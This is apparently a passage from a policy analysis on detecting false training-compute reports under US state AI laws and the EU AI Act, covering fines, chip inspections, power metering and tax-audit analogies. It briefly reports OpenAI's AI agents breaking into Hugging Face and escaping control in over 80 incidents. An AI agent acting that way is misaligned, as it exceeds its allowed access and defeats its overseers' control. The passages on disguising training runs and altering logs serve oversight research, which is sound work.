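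The attorney general could also demand the company's records, but a recent case shows that a company can resist. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI still admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more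 than 80 incidents, after publicly disclosing only 27.

The most useful document to demand about training compute may be the estimate the developer sent to the European Commission. A developer that sells a model above 10^26 FLOP in the EU should have sent one, because the model is far above the EU's threshold. The example developer would have to either give the Commission the same false figure, and risk a fine of up to 600 million, or keep a document that contradicts its American claim. The two figures could legitimately differ if a developer generated a lot of synthetic data, but it should be able to show the calculation.

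### What registration and audits add

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Large frontier developers must register with a new state office called DIGIT by 1 January 2027. A spokesperson declined to say what the state would do to companies that fail to register.

The office will publish a list of registered companies, so employees, journalists and competitors can see who is missing. Competitors have a small financial reason to complain, because registered companies share the cost of running the office. But the list will not name models, so if the example developer has already registered because of an earlier model, the list would not reveal that it is hiding a new one.

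The office could fix this without a new law. The RAISE Act lists what a registration must contain, such as names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but also lets the office require other information, so it could ask each company to list its recent models and the training compute of each. A developer that wanted to hide a model would then have to put a false figure in writing. The RAISE Act's fine for false information in a registration is only $1,000 a day, but under New York's penal law it is a felony to knowingly file a false document with a state office to defraud the state. A company that denied having any frontier model would still not have to register.

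Illinois is the first state to require annual outside audits, the Daily Herald reports. The auditor will check whether a large developer has followed its framework and published the required reports, and must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for that. To confirm that a company has reported on every frontier model, an auditor needs to know how much compute the company used to train each of its models. SB 315 does not explicitly require auditors to check this, so a cautious auditor might examine the training logs while another might accept the company's own list of frontier models. The company chooses and pays the auditor, though it may not make the payment depend on the result. A company that claims to have no frontier models does not have to hire an auditor.

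### A cap of $1 million against a gain of $400 million

If the example developer keeps its gain after being caught, a $1 million fine still leaves it $399 million better off. If detection removes the gain, a false report is profitable on average unless the probability of detection is at least 400/401, or about 99.75%. With a 21% chance of detection, the developer would still gain about $316 million on average.

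A somewhat higher cap would not have helped much. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. At $10 million, the break-even point would have been 97.6%. If all three states fined the developer $1 million each, the break-even point would be 99.3%.

None of the three laws defines what counts as one violation. If the model stays on the market for two years and the developer files nothing, the developer has failed to publish a framework and a report on the model, and may also have failed to send eight quarterly summaries. The developer would dispute that it owed the summaries, because they are required only for risk assessments it has made. The table shows the break-even points if detection removes the gain.

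| How a court counts violations | Maximum fine in California (million) | Break-even p | Maximum fine in New York (million) | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One violation | 1 | 99.8% | 1 | 99.8% |
| Each of ten missing documents | 10 | 97.6% | 28 | 93.5% |
| Each of 730 days | 730 | 35.4% | 2,188 | 15.5% |

Counting violations by model would barely change the result, because each hidden model adds a gain as well as a fine. If the example developer kept its gain, only a daily count would deter it, with break-even points of 54.8% in California and 18.3% in New York. The New York figures also depend on a court treating every missing document or day after the first as a repeat violation, although the law might require an earlier judgment for that.

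A court would probably not count each day as a separate violation. New York and Illinois set a daily fine for failing to register but do not mention days in the clauses that set the larger fines, which suggests that their legislators did not mean the larger fines to accumulate daily. The registration fine is $1,000 a day, so it would take almost 1,100 years to reach $400 million. Pending federal bills, by contrast, would set maximum fines for developers of $1 million or more per day.

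However, $400 million may overestimate what a developer gains by evading these particular laws. They do not require a licence or a waiting period before release, and most of the duties are to write and publish documents. A company that already has a framework needs little more than one extra report. If evading the law saved it only $500,000, a fine of $1 million would deter it at a detection probability of 33% if detection also removed the saving, and 50% if it did not. The fixed cap is therefore adequate to deter a company that only wants to avoid paperwork, but not one with something valuable to hide, such as a risk assessment that would delay a major release or alarm customers.

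### Costs beyond the fine

The attorney general can also use general consumer law, which has no fixed cap on total penalties. California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Xinhua reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, repayment of money improperly obtained, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. The state also wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices.

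Fines of $2,500 per violation can add up to a very large total if a court counts each misleading message separately. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, which the trial judge had calculated at $1,250 per violation. At the full $2,500, the example developer would owe $400 million after 160,000 violations. The developer might commit that many if it told every business customer that its model was below the threshold, but not if it said nothing. The state would also have to convince a court that the claim was likely to mislead customers and that the total was proportionate.

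Similarly, New York's attorney general can sue companies over repeated or persistent illegality, and the state's highest court held in *People v. Greenberg* (2016) that a court may order defendants in such cases to give up their profits. These orders matter because SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not themselves take away the gain from a violation. But a court might struggle to work out how much profit came from a missing report.

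Private lawsuits add some risk, although the New York and Illinois laws expressly give private parties no right to sue, and in California only the attorney general can seek the fine. According to the law firm Steptoe, whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue under SB 53. If a hidden model later injured someone, proof that the developer had evaded the law could help the victims in an ordinary negligence case, and investors might sue if the share price fell. The negligence and investor claims depend on later losses, so they deter a developer less if it expects its model to cause no harm.

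Damage to a developer's reputation could cost it more than any of these fines. If exposure drove away customers and cost the example developer $800 million in profit, equal to 4% of its annual turnover, that loss would deter it as much as the federal fine of twice the gain, with the same break-even points of 33% and 50%.

It is uncertain whether customers would react that strongly. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that US regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts, and estimated that the damage to their reputations was more than 7.5 times their total legal penalties. But *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little of the loss could be reputational.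 The results probably differ because false accounts hurt the investors and partners a company depends on, while pollution mostly hurts other people.

A false compute claim is probably more like pollution. It deceives a regulator and exposes the public to risk, while customers still get the model they paid for. Banks, hospitals and government agencies might still care, since they may need to show that their suppliers obey safety laws. Investors would also have reason to wonder what else the company had misreported.

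OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to add rules to SB 53. Being caught evading a law it had campaigned for would embarrass a company. But support for a law is weak evidence that a company will obey it, particularly when violations are hard to detect.

### The first allegations under SB 53

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, concerned the safeguards for the GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI answered that its safety framework required the extra safeguards only if a model with high cyber risk could also operate independently for long periods, and that this model could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

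The second accusation came in September and alleged at least three violations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that OpenAI had promised in a new framework, published in May, to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control (the danger that a model escapes human oversight). OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older internal framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not cover loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with SB 53.

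If a court found three violations, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million under California's law and $7 million under New York's.

California has apparently not taken action over the missing tiers. The attorney general's office announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and sued two months later, but the suit centres on the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the complaint cites the unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state does accuse OpenAI in the complaint of failing to follow its own internal policies, which is close to what the Midas Project alleges. Suing under the older laws also lets the state ask for profits and court orders that SB 53 does not provide.

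The Midas Project could make its accusation without a subpoena or an inside source, by comparing OpenAI's published framework with the reports OpenAI published on each model. But if a developer claims that training its model took less than 10^26 FLOP, a watchdog has no published figure to check the claim against. It has to get evidence from the company's staff, its suppliers or the chips used for training.

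## Inspecting chips and data centres: how likely a false report is to be caught

A regulator that checked only the example developer's paperwork would probably miss the false report, because the true figure is 1.67 times the reported one and honest estimates of the same training run can differ by a factor of two. The chip supplier's records would help, but they leave a wide range of possible totals. Inspecting a few hundred randomly chosen chips could expose the false figure about 95% of the time if the chips kept suitable logs, which they don't yet do.

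### Comparing estimates on paper

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator compare several estimates of the compute used in the same training run. The developer would submit one based on its hardware and another based on its parameter and token counts. The regulator could add a third based on electricity use. The AI Act already requires a model's documentation to include its known or estimated energy consumption.

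Suppose again that the example developer used 16,384 H100 chips at 40% utilisation for about 26 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the run used about 14.6 gigawatt-hours. A run of 16 days would have used only 8.8, so an electricity bill could expose a false claim of 16 days. The bill would be much less useful against a developer that gave the right dates but claimed 24% utilisation, because chips waiting for data still draw a lot of power.

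Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch between estimates as evidence of a violation only if it was implausibly large, which they put at more than tenfold. By that standard, a report of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP would look false only if another estimate exceeded 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The factor of two applies when some of the inputs are guesses. An auditor with complete utilisation logs and token counts could therefore reasonably ask the example developer to explain a gap of 67%, though the gap would not prove that anyone had lied.

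A bigger weakness is that two estimates based on the same company's false records can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Erben and colleagues accept that the comparison can't detect fraud, and that direct verification would require giving the regulator or a trusted third party access to the hardware.

The volume of records is a practical problem too. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so a log for each chip would be long and messy. Erben and colleagues suggest letting developers submit averages for utilisation, running time and the number of chips in use. Averages are easier for everyone but give an auditor less to check. A regulator could accept them and then ask for the full logs from a few days it chooses.

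### What cloud providers can confirm

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which keep their own records for billing. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that these providers can already tell from non-confidential information what type of work a customer is doing and how much compute it uses. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for several weeks is probably training a large model.

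The example developer's provider could confirm that it rented out 16,384 chips for about 26 days. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 3.75 × 10^25 operations. At the usual utilisation of 20% to 60%, the total would be between 0.75 × 10^25 and 2.25 × 10^25, a range that includes both the true figure and the false one.

Billing records give only an upper bound on training compute, as Erben and colleagues point out, because the customer may also have used the chips for other work. The records are therefore more useful for clearing honest developers than for catching dishonest ones. A company that rented 5,000 H100s for 20 days cannot have reached 10^25 FLOP on them, even at full speed. By contrast, 16,384 chips running for 36 days would exceed 10^25 FLOP at just 20% utilisation if they were used only to train one model. For cases in between, the regulator needs data on how heavily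 the chips were used. Providers can estimate this from traffic between chips. The estimate is more precise than one based on billing data, but it is still only an upper bound.

If a developer uses several providers, no single provider can see the developer's total compute use. A RAND Corporation game-theoretic model of detection, described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), illustrates that many records of small jobs can in theory add up to a large training run. A regulator should therefore combine a customer's records across providers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2025) concludes that cloud providers' data could probably reveal training runs split up this way. Heim and colleagues note that few companies can supply chips on this scale, which limits the number of records to collect, but that sharing customer data between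 competitors may raise antitrust problems.

The European Commission would also struggle to obtain the records because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so it would need help from other governments or the providers. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their providers for a record to submit as proof. An honest developer would lose little by taking part. But the record is less independent when the developer and the provider belong to the same group, as at Google. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to ask.

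### Recognising training from its power use

Regulators could also install their own meters. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to recognise training from a data centre's total power use without trusting its operator. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. This produces a rhythm that a meter on the supply cable can pick up. Answering users' requests produces no such steady rhythm, because the mix of requests keeps changing.

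In simulations, the method recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a data centre with no large training run. Inspectors would therefore have to combine many recordings before accusing anyone.

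Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways an operator might disguise training. With a full day of recordings and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they still caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise. In small experiments, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% to 267% more compute. If the same were true at full scale, the example developer would need at least 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.5 × 10^25, which would reduce its gain.

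These results come from simulated power data, and other workloads whose power use fluctuates in a similar way would also trigger a detection. The meter shows when a large training run took place, but not how many operations it performed. It could expose a developer that claimed 16 days of training when the run lasted 26, but probably not one that misstated only its utilisation.

Cloud providers could look more closely, using sensors already built into the chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Kimpson et al., 2026) reports that this approach identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them. The approach works partly because training involves working backwards through a model to correct its parameters, which takes extra energy that is hard to avoid.

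### Shavit's proposal

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed a system that would let inspectors trace a training run from the chips that performed it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named the paper after a language model that took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The system would work as follows:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses it and copies the part of the model in its memory. The chip keeps a hash, a short code calculated from the copy that works like a fingerprint. The developer stores the copy itself.
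2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of all the developer's chips. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. The developer has to account for each hash with a transcript. Inspectors test whether the training it describes would really have produced the logged copy.
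5. Inspectors use the verified transcript to work out the run's total compute and compare it with the developer's report.

The example developer reported a run that ended at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, but the real run continued to 1.5 × 10^25. If a sampled chip logged a hash during the last 40% of the real run, the reported training history cannot account for it. The developer would have to hand over the full transcript, offer a false one or refuse. Shavit compares refusing to a company not cooperating with a financial audit, which is itself a sign of guilt.

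Inspectors need physical access to chips because a company with unlimited time can defeat a chip's security features. Most such attacks leave damage that an inspector would notice. Inspectors also need a complete register of chips, since they cannot sample a chip they don't know about. Shavit considers a register feasible because very few factories make advanced chips.

The system would let developers keep their data and models confidential. Developers would hand over hashes of their transcripts and run the test jointly with the inspectors, using a secure procedure.

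### How many chips to inspect

Let f be the share of the developer's chips that took part in the run, d the chance that a sampled chip from the run reveals it, and s the number of chips in the sample. One randomly chosen chip reveals the run with probability f × d. The chance that at least one chip in the sample does so is

1 − (1 − fd)^s

This is a simplified form of Shavit's equation, in which d depends on how often the chips log their memory. If each chip logs its memory once every ten days on average and inspectors look back over 30 days, about 95% of the chips in the run will have at least one log, so d is about 0.95.

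Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP over 90 days. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation the run needs about 32,500 chips. In a fleet of one million, the fraction of chips used in the run, f, is 3.25%. If inspecting any one of these chips would reveal the run, a sample of 100 chips from the fleet has a 96% probability of exposing it. If only half of them have a usable log, the probability is 81%.

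A fleet of one million H100s is large but realistic. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI compute is equivalent to around 20 million H100s, and that OpenAI used around 10% or more of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The table shows the results for runs of different sizes, each lasting 90 days in a fleet of one million chips.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chips in the run | Detection with 100 chips, d = 1 | Detection with 100 chips, d = 0.5 | Sample needed for 95%, d = 1 |
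|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 28% | 15% | 920 |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 4,880 | 39% | 22% | 610 |
| 10^26 | 32,500 | 96% | 81% | 91 |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 48,800 | 99% | 92% | 60 |

A threshold ten times lower requires a sample about ten times larger, so the EU's threshold would be much harder to enforce by sampling than the American states' threshold. The required sample also grows roughly in proportion to the developer's fleet. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes up ten times as large a share of 100,000 chips as of a million, and with the smaller fleet about 90 inspections are enough for a detection rate of 95%. The length of the run has little effect if inspectors return every month, because a longer run uses fewer chips at a time but gives inspectors more chances to find one.

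The table assumes that a log from any stage of the run would reveal it, but a log made before the run crosses the threshold could equally come from a smaller, permitted run. Shavit therefore guarantees his detection rates only for runs of at least twice the threshold. Inspectors can do better when a developer has reported a figure, because any log made after the run passes that figure contradicts the report.

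For the example developer, that means the last 40% of a run of about 26 days, or between ten and eleven days. At one log every ten days, 65% of the chips would have logged something incriminating. If the developer's 16,384 chips belong to a fleet of one million, a sample of 100 has a 66% chance of catching the false report, and a sample of 280 has a 95% chance. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so checking 280 would take one person about three and a half months.

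Even an inspection with a high detection rate may fail to deter false reports. Suppose, as before, that the regulator audits half of all reports and can prove 70% of the errors it finds. With a sample of 280 chips, the overall detection probability is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.7, or 33%. That is higher than the 21% in the first example but below the 40% break-even point for a penalty of 600 million. If the regulator inspected 280 chips for every report, the probability would rise to 66.5%. That would be more than enough to deter the developer if detection removed its gain, but just short of the 66.7% needed if the developer kept the gain. A hash that contradicts the report should be strong evidence, so the chance of proof might well exceed 70%.

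For the whole world, Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That is equivalent to 30 million H100s, still more than the world has by Epoch AI's estimate. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year. That would take around 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

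### Which parts exist today

Some of what inspectors would need already exists. Chips have serial numbers, developers keep training logs, and cloud providers keep billing records. Chipmakers can also restrict a chip to software they have approved. Nvidia used this technique to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips, and Shavit's logging software would rely on it too.

The complete system does not exist. In 2025 Erben and colleagues wrote that the technology was not yet available and that introducing it everywhere would take a joint effort by governments, chipmakers, cloud providers and developers. Shavit listed unsolved problems, including the lack of a reliable way for inspectors to tell a real transcript from a fake one without repeating the whole run, which would take as much computing as the original. Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and in 2023 there was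 no straightforward way to tell which ones were training a model. The 2026 studies of power use and chip sensors have partly solved this problem. Many older chips lack the necessary security features and may never get them.

Experts disagree about how long the rest will take. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Those estimates concern rival states, whose government hackers might try to defeat the system. A regulator overseeing domestic companies has an easier task, because it can punish a company for refusing an inspection. According to the brief, outsiders can already verify how much compute a developer uses and what share goes to training, or will be able to soon. Human auditors could do this with some access and trust, and tamper-detecting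 power meters could help them.

Auditors could apply the sampling formula to ordinary logs in the meantime. An ordinary log is easier to alter than a hash locked in a chip, so d would be lower. If d were 0.1, catching the example developer 95% of the time would take about 1,800 chip logs, which software could read quickly. But the formula assumes each log is a separate chance to find the error. If the developer altered all its logs in the same way, checking 1,800 would be no more useful than checking one. Auditors would need to compare the logs with something the developer does not control, such as a power meter or a provider's records.

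Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more complete set of accounts, in which each company would keep a database of all its compute that records the chip-hours, user and purpose of every job. They designed it to verify a slowdown in AI research, and argue that with strong auditing it could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That would be precise enough to expose the example developer if the 6% applied to a single training run, but not if it applied to the company's total compute. In a fleet of one million chips, 6% of a year's compute is about 75 times what a run of 10^25 FLOP needs.

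Anthropic may soon have independent evaluators on site who could check its reports of compute use. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, the company described how it divides its compute between uses. It also said it planned to give evaluators from several organisations access to data and systems comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. With that access, they could compare a compute report with the original logs. However, the arrangement is voluntary, and a company with something to hide would be less likely to offer it.

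Chip inspections could also become less useful before they are ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a sceptical view that developers will increasingly spread training over many sites, which could make large runs much harder to detect physically within a decade. More efficient training would also make runs harder to detect, because a run that needs fewer chips is less likely to show up in a sample.

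### Alarms based on outside estimates

Without inspections, a regulator might look for false reports by comparing them with outsiders' estimates. Analysts can estimate a model's training compute from its performance on tests, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such estimates to spot-check models that developers report as below the threshold.

Outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, as its co-founder McCandlish has said. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, made the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). McCandlish explained that much of the recent improvement in AI came from better algorithms, not only more compute, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). If a company finds a way to get the same performance from half the compute, an estimate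 based on performance will be twice the true figure.

That gap is larger than the example developer's. If outsiders estimate that a model took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and its developer reports 0.9 × 10^26, the developer may be lying, or it may train more efficiently than the outsiders assumed.

The regulator could not fix this by lowering every estimate by the same percentage. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though Anthropic has no access to their data. If it is right, a correction that suited Anthropic would make the estimates for less efficient companies too low, and the regulator would miss some of their false reports. Some of the high estimates for Anthropic may also have been right. Its statements cover only most of the models it released in 2026, and a commenter on backslashN's post pointed out that the largest ones may still have exceeded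 10^26 FLOP.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, which would bring more of its own models under regulation. The change would also settle many disputes about outside estimates, because a model trained with 0.9 or 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would be far above the new threshold in both cases. But similar disputes would arise over smaller models near the new threshold, and chip inspectors would need samples ten times as large.

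Suppose developers report that 42 models are below the threshold, and two of the reports are false. Outside estimates raise an alarm for both false reports and for ten of the 40 honest ones. A regulator that requested records after each alarm would find both false reports in 12 audits instead of 42. If it treated the alarms as proof and fined all 12 developers, ten of the fines would be mistakes. An honest developer would then have a 25% chance of being fined, and at a penalty of 600 million the break-even detection probability would rise from 40% to 55%.

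## The Danish tax audit experiment: what an audit threat changes

A tax return is like a training compute report in that the person filing it knows the true figure, gains by understating it and can expect the authorities to check only some returns. Tax agencies have run experiments on real taxpayers to learn what makes them report honestly. In Denmark, records that employers and banks sent to the tax agency increased honest reporting far more than the threat of an audit did.

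### How the experiment worked

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment run with the Danish tax agency on a sample of 42,784 people. About 25,000 were employees or benefit recipients, and the rest were self-employed. In the first stage, the agency thoroughly audited the 2006 tax returns of a randomly chosen half and audited none of the other half. Because the choice was random, the audits measured evasion in the whole population, not just among people who had looked suspicious.

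In the second stage, a year later, the agency sent letters to some of the employees and benefit recipients before their next returns were due. It told some of them that it would audit their returns, and told others that it would audit half of the people in their group, chosen at random. A comparison group received no letter. Everyone had already received a return filled in with the figures that employers, banks and others had reported, so the researchers could see who changed those figures and in which direction.

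### Income with and without an independent record

The first-stage audits found that people had understated their income by about 2% overall. The evasion rate was about 0.3% for income that an employer, a bank or another third party had also reported, and about 42% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was low because third parties reported about 95% of all income.

The agency did not decide at random which income third parties would report, so the comparison could partly reflect differences between people. For example, those who choose work without an employer might be more willing to cheat. But a person's share of self-reported income predicted evasion much better than social characteristics such as sex, marital status or church membership. Auditors also miss some cash income, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

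Kleven and colleagues explain the result by changing Becker's model to give each kind of income its own detection probability, rather than using one for the whole return. Someone who leaves out a salary that an employer has reported will almost certainly be caught, because a computer can compare the two figures, whereas an omitted cash payment is caught only if an auditor finds it. A person who responds sensibly to the expected penalty, p × F, can therefore still report a salary honestly in a country that rarely audits anyone.

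The study also tested whether people cheat more when they gain more from it, using points in the tax schedule where the tax rate jumps. A higher rate increases the tax saved on each hidden krone, but people hid only slightly more self-reported income when their rate was higher.

### What the letters and audits changed

The letters raised the share of people who adjusted their reported income upwards, but only by one or two percentage points. Threatening a guaranteed audit had more effect than threatening a 50% chance of one, as the model predicts, but the difference was tiny. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2019), a study of firms in Uruguay, reports that doubling the probability stated in the letters raised reported income by 0.025% and tax paid by 0.05%.

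Most people who received the letters had little to correct because third parties reported most of their income, so these small average effects do not prove that people ignore audit threats. All of the response came from self-reported income. A compute figure that nobody else reports is entirely self-reported, so an audit threat could have a larger effect on it.

An actual audit had a clearer effect. People whom the agency had audited in the first stage raised their reported income the following year by about 2,500 kroner (roughly $500) more than people it had not audited. The difference was almost all in self-reported income and came to about half the amount the auditors had found the average person hiding.

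### Who would play the employer's part for compute

For a compute report, the closest equivalents to an employer are the cloud provider that rents out the chips, the chip supplier and the electricity company. Today a regulator would have to ask them for records, whereas in Denmark the employer's figures reach the tax agency automatically, before the taxpayer files.

Suppose a third party measured the compute of every large training run and automatically sent the total to the regulator. The regulator would notice every mismatch without an audit, so the detection probability would equal the chance of proof. If that chance is 70%, as in the first example, the detection probability would rise from 21% to 70%. The EU's maximum fine would then deter the example developer even if it kept its gain, because the break-even point in that case is 66.7%.

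A record that covers only part of the calculation could reduce evasion much less. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied what happened when Ecuador's tax agency told firms that their reported revenue was lower than third-party records implied. The firms raised their reported revenue, but for every extra dollar they also reported 96 cents of extra costs, which the agency could not check as easily. As a result, the tax they owed barely changed.

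The example developer could do the same by confirming its cloud provider's chip count and dates but understating utilisation, so the independent record would also have to include utilisation.

The third party's incentives also matter. An employer normally wants to report wages because it can deduct them from its taxable profit. A cloud provider has no such reason to report a customer's compute accurately, and may not want to upset a customer that spends hundreds of millions a year. The law would probably have to fine providers for false records too. Collusion would still be risky for a large provider because many employees would know about it, an argument Kleven, Kreiner and Saez made about employers in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (2016).

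### Uruguay: the warning mattered, the probability hardly did

An experiment in Uruguay is a better test of the audit threat. At the time, firms kept their value added tax (VAT) invoices on paper, and the tax agency could check them only during an audit. In August 2015, the agency sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. In the main group of 16,392, some firms received a standard letter with general tax information. Most received the same letter with two added numbers: the probability that the agency would audit that year's return within the next three years, and the usual fine.

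Bergolo and colleagues calculated the audit probabilities and fines from random samples of 50 similar firms, which let them vary the numbers without lying. The probabilities ranged from 2% to 25%, and the fines from 15% to 68% of the unpaid tax.

Over the following year, firms that received the audit numbers paid 7.0% more VAT than firms that received the standard letter. In the second year the effect was about half as large and no longer statistically significant. Another letter, which warned that evading taxes doubles the chance of an audit, raised payments by 7.1%. But a letter that listed the schools, police cars and houses that unpaid taxes could buy, without mentioning audits, also raised payments by 5.1% in the first year. Much of the first-year effect may therefore have come from receiving any pointed message from the tax agency.

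Raising the stated audit probability made almost no difference. A version of the standard model, adjusted to match Uruguay's rate of evasion, predicted that each extra percentage point of audit probability would raise VAT payments by about 4.5%. Measured payments instead fell by 0.06% per point, and the data rule out an increase much above 0.4%. A higher stated fine had no measurable effect either.

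In a survey nine months later, firms that had received no information about audits estimated the probability of an audit at 40.7% on average, while the true figure was 11.7%. Firms that had received the audit numbers estimated it at 35.2%, so the letter made firms pay more even though it also made them think an audit was less likely. The survey is weaker evidence than the tax records because this comparison uses answers from only about 500 firms.

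These firms evaded much less than the break-even formula predicts. The average fine was 30.6% of the unpaid tax, and a firm that was caught also had to pay the tax, so the break-even detection probability was 1/1.306, or 77%. The firms overestimated their chance of being caught, but even their estimate was well below 77%. A risk-neutral firm should therefore have evaded everything it could, but the actual evasion rate for VAT was about 26%.

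In a separate test, 4,048 high-risk firms were told that their chance of an audit the following year was either 25% or 50%. The firms with the higher chance paid about 5% more, but the difference could be due to luck. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of around 10%, so this test is weaker evidence that firms ignore probabilities, but it does rule out a response as large as the model predicts.

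Bergolo and colleagues think the best explanation is that the thought of an audit frightened owners into paying more, whatever its probability. If AI developers reacted the same way, a regulator would gain more from reminding them that audits happen than from raising the audit rate from 10% to 20%.

### How US corporations behaved after an audit

Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) point out that the basic model gives little guidance on what taxpayers do after an audit, because it assumes that they already know the audit rate and the penalty. In practice, a company learns about both from an audit.

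*Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2015) used data from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. It found that corporations became gradually more aggressive in reducing their taxes for a few years after an audit, then sharply less so. A preliminary draft, *The Impact of Legal Enforcement* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2012), gives figures, though the published ones may differ. The draft used returns since 1996 to compare each company's effective tax rate (tax paid as a share of profit) before and after an audit. The rate was 8.8% lower in the year after the audit and 21.3% lower by about the fifth year, then rose to about 14% below its original level.

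The draft attributes the pattern to what companies learn after an audit. A company that expected a harsh penalty may discover that the real one is mild. Each year without another audit then suggests that the IRS does not consider the company high-risk. After several years, the company starts to expect another audit and becomes more careful. Laboratory studies use the term "bomb-crater effect" for the belief that an audit makes another one unlikely for a while. The name comes from soldiers in the First World War who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second shell would not land in the same place.

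Both p and F in the formula are therefore the developer's beliefs, and an audit can lower them. Suppose the example developer expects the AI Act's maximum fine of 600 million, but learns from its first case that the Commission sets fines at the same fraction of the maximum as it did for Facebook. F falls to 261 million, and the break-even detection probability rises from 40% to 61%. A lenient first penalty could make the next false report more attractive.

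The evidence on companies is mixed. When a company's tax rate falls after an IRS audit, the audit may not have caused the fall, because the IRS does not choose corporations at random and may audit a company just as it starts to expand its tax planning. An article in ProMarket reports the opposite result, with companies avoiding less tax once an audit began and for at least three years after it ended. The effect was stronger when several countries' tax agencies audited a company at once. That study used cash taxes, which can include back taxes from the audit itself, so it may overstate the improvement.

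*Do IRS Audits Deter Corporate Tax Avoidance?* (Hoopes, Mescall and Pittman, 2012) examined the audit rate rather than the effects of a past audit. It found that US public companies paid about 7% more tax, relative to their profits, when the probability of an audit was 37% than when it was 19%. This study was not an experiment either, but it suggests that large companies respond more to the probability of an audit than Uruguay's small firms did.

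*Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018) followed individual taxpayers whom the IRS had audited at random between 2006 and 2009. Those audited paid substantially more tax in the following years, but the effect faded quickly for income without third-party reports. Sophisticated taxpayers responded less than others.

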